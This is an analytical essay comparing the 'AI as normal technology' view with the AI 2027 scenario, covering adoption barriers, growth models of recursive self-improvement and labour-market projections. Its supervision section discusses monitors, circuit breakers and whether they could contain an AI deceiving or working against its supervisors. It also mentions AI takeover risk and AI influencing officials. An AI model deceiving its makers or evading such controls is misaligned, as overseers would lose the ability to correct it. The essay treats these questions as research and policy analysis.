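The reply is stronger on who needs to adopt AI. In *AI 2027* the organisations that matter most are the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already know how to use their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, because much of it is classified and it raises its own problems. They therefore have a good answer for the economy as a whole, in which millions of firms have to change, but not for a few organisations that could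 shift the balance of power while most offices carried on as before.

### Could AI do the work of its own adoption?

A capable AI system might study a firm's files, ask the staff how they handle unusual cases and propose a new way of working, which electric motors could not do for factories. The AI Futures Project thinks AI already fits into offices easily because it is general and in some ways like a person. A lawyer, for example, can consult it much as she would a paralegal. The group also doubts that learning from real use must take decades, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. Self-driving cars may have taken so long because current AI needs far more examples than a person does, and future AI may need fewer.

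Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many obstacles lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Testing a new medical treatment often requires thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, however quickly the drug was found. This argument is convincing for trials, licences and liability, where people have to wait or give permission, but less so for unreliable software, undocumented knowledge and the difficulty of connecting AI to old computer systems. Narayanan counts these last three among the barriers too, but a more skilled worker gets through such problems sooner. The AI Futures Project adds that a superintelligent system could influence officials to cut red tape.

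If AI became that capable, the main thing left to slow the transition would be human refusal. Narayanan and Kapoor say that societies can choose, through law and shared norms, to keep people accountable for what AI does. In the AI as Normal Technology keynote, Narayanan said that a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be dystopian even if the systems behaved as intended, and he urged his audience not to accept it as inevitable. But a slow transition would then depend on governments resisting companies that profit from going faster, and the history of electricity gives no assurance that they would.

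### Intelligence, power and supervision

Whether people could keep supervising very capable AI depends partly on how far it could surpass them. Discussions of superintelligence often rank animals, humans and AI by intelligence, with AI eventually far above the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor think power matters more, and define it as the ability to modify one's environment. Knowledge and tools have given people the power to alter the planet's climate, which their distant ancestors lacked despite having much the same biology. They see AI as another such tool, so they compare AI acting alone with people who use AI, rather than with people without it.

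A human partner adds almost nothing to a chess program, because fast calculation decides the game. Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real tasks to be like that. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits how well anyone can do in these areas, and that people are already close to that limit. Narayanan compares such tasks to predicting the weather precisely a year ahead, which chaos makes impossible.

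The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should lie where people are now. In 1980 professional pundits might have seemed the best possible forecasters, but researchers have since found individuals who do better, and teams with better methods have improved on those individuals. The group's more serious point is that AI only as capable as the brightest humans could still work many times faster, and its owners could make as many copies as they liked. This worry remains even if intelligence is distinct from power, because speed and numbers are themselves sources of power.

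Narayanan and Kapoor oppose having a person approve every action an AI system takes, because this would lose much of the benefit of automation and the people approving would soon stop looking at what they approve. They prefer methods that engineers already use. Auditors can test a system before its release, monitoring software can alert a person when something looks wrong, and circuit breakers can stop the system automatically. Each system should also get only the data and tools that its task requires. They compare the future office worker to a crane operator, who leaves the lifting to the machine but controls where the load goes. They expect supervision to fill more and more of people's working time, and it can be tiring. Simon Willison, a prominent software developer, has said that supervising coding agents leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning.

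The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but doubts that they would contain a system that was much more capable than its supervisors and worked against them. Even an intelligence agency with excellent computer security has to worry that an employee is a foreign spy. The group concludes that developers also need to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI as an engineering problem. They say developers can examine a system's internal workings, use other AI to detect deception, and withhold important work until the system has done well on less important work.

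Companies don't always take such care. The AI Futures Project cites the example of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update in 2025. The company took it down briefly, and millions of people then kept using it. A chatbot that insults people is very different from one that deceives its makers, but the episode is evidence against assuming that companies will test their systems patiently before releasing them widely.

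### Who stays in control

The political half of the normal technology view is that people and organisations will keep control of AI, largely because poorly controlled AI is bad for business. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and did well, Cruise took more risks and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after safety failures. Their counterexample is social media. It is much harder to prove that a recommendation algorithm harmed a society than to find out whether software caused a car crash, which investigators can usually do, so social media companies had less reason to be careful and regulators were slow to act.

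AI's political dangers seem closer to those of social media. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance, concentration of power and democratic backsliding are more important risks than catastrophes such as an AI takeover, because people and organisations will use AI to advance their own interests. Even if humans keep control of AI, very few people could hold that control.

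For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands, for example by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. The knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread and costs keep falling, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures to enforce the limits. If the limits worked, a few companies would control a technology on which everyone depended, and only their researchers would have the access that safety research needs. One flaw could then affect a huge number of products, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society better able to withstand harm.

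The AI Futures Project replies that hardly anyone in AI safety wants to ban freely available models while leaving the big companies alone. It would focus on regulating those companies and on international treaties, which it thinks would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of losing control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning is therefore a strong argument against licences that protect their holders, but a weaker one against limits that restrict the big companies first.

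Slow adoption gives no protection against criminals, who can use AI in an attack without reorganising anything first. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's summary of his position in May 2026, Thompson accepts their account of jobs but thinks AI's dangers are abnormal, and that even its developers don't foresee some of them. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that attackers can move quickly, and their case depends on whether AI helps defenders more. They recommend defences at the receiving end, such as better spam filters and safer web browsers, because a model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud. They also want software makers to use AI to find flaws before attackers do. But defenders are often hospitals, councils and small firms, and the obstacles that slow their use of AI in ordinary work could also slow their defences, for example by delaying the installation of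 software repairs for months.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call an AI takeover a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They consider the risk of nuclear war different because more observation is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project objects that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war as well. It also argues that uncertainty about whether a danger is real does not justify acting as though it were absent, and recalls that some people dismissed the danger of a COVID-19 pandemic in early 2020 because it rested on unproven assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor do support research and defences that would help whether or not the risk is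 real, so the dispute is mainly about precautions that would have serious drawbacks if Narayanan and Kapoor were right.

### What if AI improves itself?

Recursive self-improvement is the AI Futures Project's main point of disagreement with the normal technology view, and Narayanan and Kapoor have paid it more attention over time. In their original essay, they gave it a few sentences and expected the automation of AI research to increase gradually. In September 2025 they wrote in AI as Normal Technology that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. They acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved it. In July 2026 Narayanan told an audience in Seoul that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, and gave self-improvement as his example. He also said that companies could achieve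 it in the laboratory.

Narayanan gives several reasons for not being too worried about AI that improves itself. Self-improvement can mean very different things. An AI system might try thousands of small changes to its successor's design and keep those that work, which extends what software has done for years. Or it might replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of researchers whose ideas improve AI. The second is much harder, because AI does best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and nobody has a clear test for creativity. Narayanan also argues that an AI system able to improve itself would not automatically think like a human, transform the economy or become superintelligent. He thinks today's AI could transform the economy without further improvement, but that people would need a couple of decades to remove the barriers to its use.

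His team is testing whether AI can do research that requires judgement. Its agents get a few thousand dollars and a problem that researchers have written about in a paper that isn't yet public. The agents therefore can't look up the answer, and the researchers know the problem well enough to judge the attempt. Narayanan and Kapoor titled their August post on the early evidence "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports that the agents did all the engineering in two case studies, but that the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and if AI can do all the engineering, it may already speed up the work of people who supply the ideas.

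In 2025, the AI Futures Project expected a loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years. It does not predict a sudden jump, but continuous growth can still be too fast for anyone to adjust. Most of the speed limits are also weaker inside an AI laboratory, where staff can start using a new model at once and can often test a change by running the code, without waiting for patients, customers or courts.

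Narayanan and Kapoor have a good answer to the fear that self-improving AI would put most people out of work within months, since clinical trials and legal reforms would still take years. But they postpone the question of what happens if AI becomes better than people at building products, running organisations and influencing the officials who make the rules. They say they can't usefully plan for a world beyond the advanced AI they describe, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted computers. Yet the first company or government to have such systems could use them to gain power long before the average hospital or law firm learned to work with them.

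## What could make economic growth break with the past?

Growth depends on workers and researchers, and money can't easily increase the supply of either. Savings can buy more machines, but people have to run them. Research funded by profits also needs trained people, and new ideas get harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that steady progress in industries from farming to computer chips has required ever more research effort. AI could loosen both limits by doing the work of the people who run the machines and the people who invent better ones.

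### Machines that do all the work

A bakery with one baker gains a lot from a second oven and almost nothing from a tenth, because the baker has no time to tend it. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. If the owner could buy a robot baker with each oven, the tenth pair would bake as much bread as the first. The owner could then keep reinvesting the growing profits in more pairs.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, work out what happens when a whole economy reaches that point. If machines do every task, the economy grows each year by

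growth = g + iA − δ

Here g is the yearly improvement in technology, i is the share of output that people invest, A is what a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year, and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. Suppose technology improves by 1 percent a year, people invest 20 percent of output, a dollar's worth of machines produces 30 cents a year, and 5 percent of machines wear out. Growth is then 1 + 6 − 5 = 2 percent. When better technology raises the 30 cents to 60, growth is 8 percent, and at $1.20 it is 20 percent. Growth keeps rising as long as technology keeps improving.

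With these numbers, though, A doubles about every 70 years. Full automation would therefore bring a sudden boom only if the machines were very productive from the start or technology began to improve much faster.

Whether growth breaks with the past also depends on whether machines do every task. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which firms automate the same fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, so that automation approaches 100 percent without reaching it. Growth stays steady, and workers still receive about two thirds of income. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend little on them, while the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who noticed that services with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of spending. But if automation is fast enough compared with investment,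 nearly all income goes to the owners of machines.

Under full automation, a worker competes with a machine that anyone can copy. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages may converge to the cost of the computing needed to replicate a person's work. If a computer could translate a contract for a few cents, a human translator could not charge much more for the same job.

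### Research that speeds itself up

Growth can accelerate much more sharply if machines also do all the research. Aghion and colleagues describe this case with the formula

new ideas per year = K × A<sup>φ</sup>

K is the stock of machines, which now do the research, and A is the stock of existing ideas. The exponent φ (phi) is positive if old ideas make new ones easier to find, and negative if they make new ones harder to find. More ideas raise output, and higher output pays for more machines. If φ is positive, this feedback makes income in the model infinite by a particular date, an outcome called a singularity.

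A simpler version of the model, in which better ideas act directly as extra researchers, shows how that can happen. If φ is 1, each doubling of technology takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so something missing from the model would have to stop the process, but growth could already have become extraordinary by then.

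Aghion and colleagues doubt that φ is high, because the evidence suggests that innovation is getting harder. Part of the reason may be that each generation of scientists has more to learn before it can add anything. An AI system that could absorb far more knowledge might avoid this problem. People may also find the easiest ideas first, in which case AI would be a better fisherman but, in their words, "would not change what is in the pond". Companies would also have little reason to pay for the human part of research if every invention became obsolete almost at once.

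Growth can explode without full automation if machines and people can replace each other fairly easily. In the version of the model that allows this, the condition is

σβ > (1 − α)(1 − φ)

Machines do a share α of production tasks and a share β of research tasks, and σ measures how strongly ideas raise output. If machines do half of each kind of task and φ is also one half, growth explodes when σ is above one half. The economist Phil Trammell found and corrected a faulty step in the published proof, and Charles Jones, also an economist, has since marked the error. The condition also makes the optimistic assumption that the tasks left to humans aren't hard to replace. If they are, the shortage of people holds growth back until machines can do everything.

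Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add connections between different kinds of research. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let AI companies run more software. There is also an economic loop, because higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Cunningham and colleagues give the condition as

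ρ(M) > 1

M is a table of how strongly each input, such as software or chips, speeds up progress in itself and the others, and ρ measures how much the whole network amplifies a gain. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in either software or chips speeds up its own further progress by 0.7 percent and the other's by 0.4 percent. Neither could keep accelerating alone, because 0.7 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1 percent, progress in each speeds up by 1.1 percent, and growth accelerates.

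World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the same idea in terms of money, with growth becoming explosive when each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar in output. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 percent of other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They call the simulation simple, and its date depends on those trends continuing under conditions nobody has observed. The more durable result is that several feedback loops, each too weak to cause explosive growth alone, can cause it together.

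### The same loop as a story

*AI 2027* illustrates this process with a story about one company, OpenBrain, which trains its AI systems to be good at AI research and uses each generation to build the next. Its early assistants speed up progress in algorithms, the methods by which AI systems learn and run, by about 50 percent. By March 2027 the company is running 200,000 copies of a system that programs as well as its best engineers and much faster. Overall progress is only about four times as fast as it would be with humans alone, because each additional programmer helps less and the company has limited computing power for experiments.

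The next generation surpasses human researchers in judgement as well as programming. By September, 300,000 copies are running at about 50 times human speed, so each does about a year of thinking in a week. Computing power is still the main constraint, but algorithms now improve about 50 times as fast. Later in the story, the explosion in research leads to explosive growth in production, as AI systems plan robot factories in special economic zones and machines start to replace physical labour too.

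The scenario therefore takes bottlenecks into account, but it assumes that AI systems with better judgement would get much more out of each experiment, and that each generation would improve faster than the remaining problems got harder. These are assumptions about how strong the feedback is, and a story can illustrate them but can't test them.

### How a few slow tasks limit everything

Suppose a building permit application passes through ten offices and spends an hour in each. If software makes five of the steps instant, the application takes five hours instead of ten. If the clerks from those five offices then move to the other five, each remaining office has twice the staff and needs only half an hour. The application then takes two and a half hours, a quarter of the original time.

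The same arithmetic works for an economy in which people are the only input and tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.5, if one task becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to another, people use only about 5 percent less of it relative to the other. In the formula that Aghion and colleagues use for production, this value gives

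1/Y = the average of 1/x over all tasks

where Y is total output and x is the amount of each task that people or machines do. Start with one unit of every task, so that output is also 1. Now let AI do a share s of the tasks for free and in unlimited amounts. For these tasks, 1/x falls to zero. The other tasks make up a share 1 − s, and if their workers stay where they are and nobody joins them, 1/x is still 1. The average is therefore 1 − s, and

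Y = 1/(1 − s)

If the freed workers spread out evenly over the remaining tasks, each of these gets 1/(1 − s) times as many workers as before. For these tasks 1/x falls to 1 − s. Since they also make up a share 1 − s of all tasks, the average is (1 − s) × (1 − s), and

Y = 1/(1 − s)²

| Share of tasks that AI does for free | Output if freed workers don't move | Output if they move to other tasks |
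|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

If automating half of all tasks raised output fourfold over 35 years, the economy would grow by about 4 percent a year, twice the American average. That increase would be large but not explosive. Only full automation would remove the limit on growth altogether.

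The calculation leaves out the cost of computing and energy, machinery, and the invention of new tasks. It gives every task equal weight and assumes that an accountant can move into nursing as easily as into bookkeeping. The result is also sensitive to the elasticity. If it were 0.25 instead of 0.5, automating nine tenths of tasks would raise output only about twofold if the freed workers stayed idle and about 22-fold if they moved to the remaining tasks.

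Rapid progress in one technology may not be enough to speed up economic growth. Aghion and colleagues calculate that machines did arithmetic about 100 billion times as fast in 2016 as in 1943, yet growth did not speed up. Power stations became only modestly more efficient over the same period, because the laws of physics limit how much of a fuel's heat they can turn into electricity. An economy where arithmetic costs almost nothing still needs electricity, builders and nurses.

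Benjamin Jones, one of Aghion's co-authors, has since studied bottlenecks in research. Agrawal and colleagues report his finding that AI able to help with many tasks is more valuable than AI that is superintelligent at a few. The formula gives the same result, since making every task five times as productive would raise output fivefold, more than making half of the tasks infinitely productive would.

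Growth can be very fast despite bottlenecks, as long as automation continues. If the share of tasks that only people can do halved every ten years and the freed workers always moved to the remaining tasks, output would quadruple every ten years, or grow about 15 percent a year. Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario reaches that rate by 2030. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. The main question is therefore how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks, and the last of these may be the hardest to automate.

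### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI companies' research is the best place to look for the feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains the reasoning behind the usual test, which compares how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research effort has grown. If algorithms have improved faster, the returns to research are high enough to outweigh its increasing difficulty. In that case, once AI does all the research, better algorithms would amount to more researchers, and progress would accelerate.

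In the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, algorithms have improved about as fast as research resources have grown. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by two thirds each year, while the number of staff and the amount of computing for experiments have each roughly tripled yearly. By this test, fully automated AI research would be on the border between steady and accelerating progress.

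AI has not taken over all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is now. They look for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies added no more people or computing power. This requires

return to research × effort gained from better AI × ability gained from better algorithms > 1

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, and put the first term at 1 and the last at 6.5. The middle term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15 percent more productive. Two consecutive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, differ by one point.

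Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that productivity rises 9 percent with each point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded. At 15 percent a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

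The true figure could easily be lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and a survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would mean only about 4 percent per point. The staff were also judging their own productivity, and research needs computing power as well as labour, so total research effort probably rose by less.

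But an average over 16 points could hide a recent acceleration. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight had brought the whole fourfold gain, each recent point would have been worth about 19 percent, above the threshold. The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold. Changing only that number in the formula lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, below their estimate of 9 percent per point. The calculation is therefore weak evidence about whether AI research is above the threshold, though it does give good reason not to be confident either way.

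A loop too weak to sustain itself can still matter a great deal. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that self-improvement in general might bring important progress without explosive growth. If each gain led to another 60 percent as large, roughly what 9 percent against a threshold of 15 implies, a one-off boost to research would eventually add up to two and a half times its original size. The further gains would fade, and companies would need more people or computing power to keep making progress.

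More direct evidence of AI's part in AI research comes mostly from AI companies. By Anthropic's count, its engineers each merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They probably didn't make eight times as much progress, since in the GitHub study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, finished releases rose far less than lines of code. Anthropic also compared AI and human decisions about what to do next in a research project. Its model Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. This result is more interesting because choosing well is part of the judgement that AI has supposedly lacked.

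Recent models also beat people at improving a well-defined piece of software, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but the models often fail at complicated debugging. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that goes to running AI programmers had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the starting figure, outsiders can't tell how large that share is now, because it could have risen from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.5 to 50 percent.

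Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development says that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the measurement also depends on Claude. The company has reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

These two findings are compatible. In the bottleneck calculation, if 26 percent of tasks took no time, the whole process would speed up by about 35 percent if the freed researchers were not reassigned, and by about 83 percent if they moved to other tasks. Both gains are less than a doubling, and they would be smaller if people still had to supervise the work. The rapid rise in Claude's share is a better reason to expect acceleration than the current pace is, provided the ratings are sound and the remaining work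 is not much harder.

Even a real acceleration might be narrow or temporary. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI could keep getting better at tasks whose results a computer can check, but not much better at most paid work. Its progress could also speed up for a while and then slow down. For example, if a program uses computer chips at half their possible efficiency, AI can at most double its speed, and further progress then depends on finding some other improvement.

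### Chips, power and experiments

AI systems that do research and the experiments they run both need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to the final training of its models, and the rest to experiments and other development work. If a company had a million AI researchers, most of them might therefore have to wait to test their ideas. Better researchers could choose experiments more carefully, but an attempt to measure how far extra research labour can replace computing power was inconclusive.

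Better algorithms may depend on more computing power. Studies of past progress find that many improvements help large AI systems much more than small ones. In the most extreme version, a new method doesn't help until a company has enough chips, so research alone would soon stop producing better AI. But the problem may be smaller than past progress suggests, because companies expected to have more chips every year and so had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale. If the supply stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that make better use of the chips they already have.

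The world's AI computing capacity increases about 3.3-fold a year, and the computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. But spending on chips and power stations can't outgrow the economy forever. A budget of $100 billion that tripled every year would pass $24 trillion after five years, most of what the United States now produces in a year. To sustain that growth, AI would have to make the whole economy much larger, or computing much cheaper, before then. The economic feedback loop could do this, but it is slower than the research loop because a chip factory takes years to build, while a new algorithm can spread through a company in a day.

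Physical limits matter even more outside AI laboratories. Aghion and colleagues consider a superintelligent system that improves its own thinking without limit. Production would explode too if the system could also keep inventing better ways to do physical work, but it might grow only modestly if physical work has a firm ceiling. Benjamin Jones's work suggests the ceiling might be hard to raise because experiments, regulatory approval and adoption would still take time, as Narayanan and Kapoor also argue.

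AI companies also need permission to build data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and developers have cancelled $85 billion worth of projects over three years. Companies can often build somewhere else, but if progress in AI continues to require much more computing power, a county council can delay that progress by refusing a building permit.

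## How far apart are the scenarios in numbers?

Korinek and colleagues' model can produce either a smooth transition or an economic break by 2030 from the same equations, depending only on the assumptions about AI and the job market. People who disagree about AI's economic effects can therefore trace their disagreement to a few numbers, such as how much office work AI will do in 2030.

### Six inputs

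The model divides the American economy into tasks, such as reviewing a contract, and weights each by what employers pay for it. AI directly affects only the tasks in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of workers. It affects other workers, such as electricians and waiters, indirectly, through the demand for their work and competition for their jobs.

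AI's reach is the share of all tasks that it can affect, and its use is how often people do those tasks with it. A law firm might own software that can review any contract but use it on only four in ten. The model also includes how much AI raises productivity when people use it and how often it automates work instead of helping a worker. Two more inputs are how many new tasks appear for displaced workers and how well those workers can look for jobs outside their old group of occupations.

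| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use: how often people do those tasks with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of a job search in the other group, compared with one's own | 17% | 8% | 4% |

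All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with AI able to affect 14 percent of tasks and people using it for a tenth of those, or 1.4 percent of paid work. The values for 2030 are assumptions, some better supported than others. The modest scenario's figure for new tasks matches what Acemoglu and Restrepo found for 1987 to 2017, when new tasks created work for people at half the rate that automation displaced it. The extreme scenario assumes no new tasks, a much sharper shift against workers than they measured. The modest scenario's automation share fits how people use Claude's website, where about half of conversations look like delegation. The extreme scenario's share assumes that most people hand whole jobs to agents.

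| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth, a year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
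| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest scenario, AI adds about ten months of growth over four years, which few people would notice. The substantial scenario would feel like a boom, since growth in 1999, the best year of the dot-com era, was 4.7 percent. Labour's share of income would also fall almost as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. But Korinek and colleagues think the American job market has coped with shifts of that size before, so this still counts as a smooth transition.

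The extreme scenario is a structural break in which growth would rise above its historical range and workers would receive less than half of national income. Total unemployment would exceed its peak after the 2008 financial crisis, just under 10 percent, even though the economy would be booming. The three scenarios diverge mostly after the end of 2027.

### From tasks to productivity

A short calculation comes close to the model's results for total factor productivity:

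productivity gain ≈ reach × use × gain × labour share

Economists express the gain as a natural logarithm so that successive gains can be added. In the substantial scenario it is 0.45, which means that AI cuts the cost of a task by 36 percent. AI does 0.30 × 0.40 = 12 percent of the work that people used to do. Multiplying this share by the gain and by labour's 60 percent share of all costs gives 0.12 × 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.032, or a little over 3 percent.

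| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach × use × gain × labour share | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 × 0.6 | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45 × 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80 × 0.6 |
| Result, converted to percent | 0.7% | 3.3% | 15.5% |
| Full model | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |

The shortcut works well for small changes but overshoots by two percentage points in the extreme scenario, because it weights every saving by the task's original share of spending. When AI makes contract reviews very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, so further price cuts matter less.

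The same bottleneck effect limits how far productivity can rise in the model. If AI did all cognitive work for free, it would do about 37 percent of the economy's tasks, because cognitive work is 62 percent of the 60 percent that people do. By the formula for freed workers who move to other tasks, productivity would then be 1/(1 − 0.37)², or about two and a half times as high as before. This gain could happen only once, so growth of 15 percent a year could not continue indefinitely unless machines also took over physical work or research sped up.

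GDP rises much more than productivity in the extreme scenario because AI makes investment more profitable. By 2030 the country has 56 percent more machines, buildings and computers than it would have had without AI. This extra capital accounts for most of the difference between the 13 percent gain in productivity and the 32 percent gain in GDP.

### A sceptic's estimate with the same method

The best-known low estimate of AI's economic effect, from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025; working paper 2024), uses almost the same calculation. It relies on Hulten's theorem, which implies that the gain to the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks AI affects multiplied by the average saving on each.

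Acemoglu assumed that AI could be used for about 20 percent of tasks, and that firms would find this profitable for 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Early trials suggested that AI cut labour costs by about 27 percent, and labour made up 53.5 percent of total costs. Multiplying these figures (0.046 × 0.27 × 0.535) gives 0.0066, so productivity would be 0.66 percent higher after ten years. He thought even this might be too high, because the trials had used tasks that were easy for AI to learn, and his lower estimate was 0.53 percent.

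These inputs are nearly the same as those of the modest scenario, in which AI does 4 percent of the work and cuts the cost of that work by 26 percent. The main difference is that the modest scenario reaches these levels by 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of the work and cuts its cost by 55 percent. Acemoglu and someone who expects the extreme scenario can therefore agree on how task savings add up to a national gain, but they disagree about how many tasks AI will do and how well it will do them.

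Acemoglu based his cost savings figures on early AI assistants, before agents could carry out long projects. According to Korinek and colleagues' figures, AI was already doing 1.4 percent of paid work in mid-2026, almost a third of what Acemoglu expected after a decade. The two measures are not identical, but his inputs now look more like a lower bound than a central estimate.

### Who gets the gain

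Whether AI automates work or augments workers affects the distribution of income but not the productivity formula. Suppose an insurer pays clerks $100 to process a batch of claims, and software can do it for $90. Replacing the clerks saves the economy $10, but they lose $100, of which $90 goes to the owners of the software and the computers it runs on. If the software only helped the clerks work faster, they would still receive most of the money.

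In the extreme scenario, 90 percent of AI's work is automation. Suppose the economy would have produced $100 in 2030 without AI, with $60 going to workers and $40 to owners of capital. With AI, it produces $132, but workers still receive about $60, or 45 percent. Nearly the whole gain goes to owners of capital, whose income rises by 81 percent.

Income also moves from cognitive workers to other workers, who gain almost exactly what cognitive workers lose. Without AI, cognitive workers would have earned about $37 of the $60. With it, they earn about $26, because there are a fifth fewer cognitive jobs and those jobs pay less. A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore their total income. Everyone else, including the owners of capital, would still have about $95, compared with $63 without AI. The United States spends roughly that share of GDP on Social Security and Medicare together,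 and no country has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology. Korinek and colleagues cite the American towns that lost industries to Chinese imports as evidence that compensation mostly doesn't happen on its own.

The calculation treats cognitive workers as a single group. A payment that restored the group's total income might still leave a laid-off accountant much poorer than before if part of it went to colleagues who kept their jobs. A government would also have to raise the money and identify the people who lost income.

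### How the assumptions change the result

Wages depend heavily on how quickly investors can supply more capital. If chips and data centres are plentiful, competition keeps their price down and more of AI's benefits reach workers than if they are scarce and their owners can charge more. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital. Five years of saving at past rates would supply less than that, but they reason that computing capacity attracts money from all over the world and takes only a year or two to build.

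| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental price (extreme scenario) | GDP, compared with no AI | Average wage, compared with no AI | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21.3% | −9.2% | 41.2% |
| 3% (main case) | +32.4% | +9.7% | 45.2% |
| 6% | +37.2% | +18.3% | 46.9% |
| No limit | +43.3% | +30.1% | 49.1% |

The same AI could therefore leave the average wage 9 percent lower or 30 percent higher than it would have been. Allen explains Engels' pause in a similar way, with British wages stagnating while capital was scarce and recovering once there was enough of it. If local opposition, power shortages or a lack of chips slow data centre construction, the top row becomes more likely. But in the model, AI spreads at the same speed however scarce capital is. Scarce chips would probably slow automation too, which would protect some of the workers who lose out in the top row.

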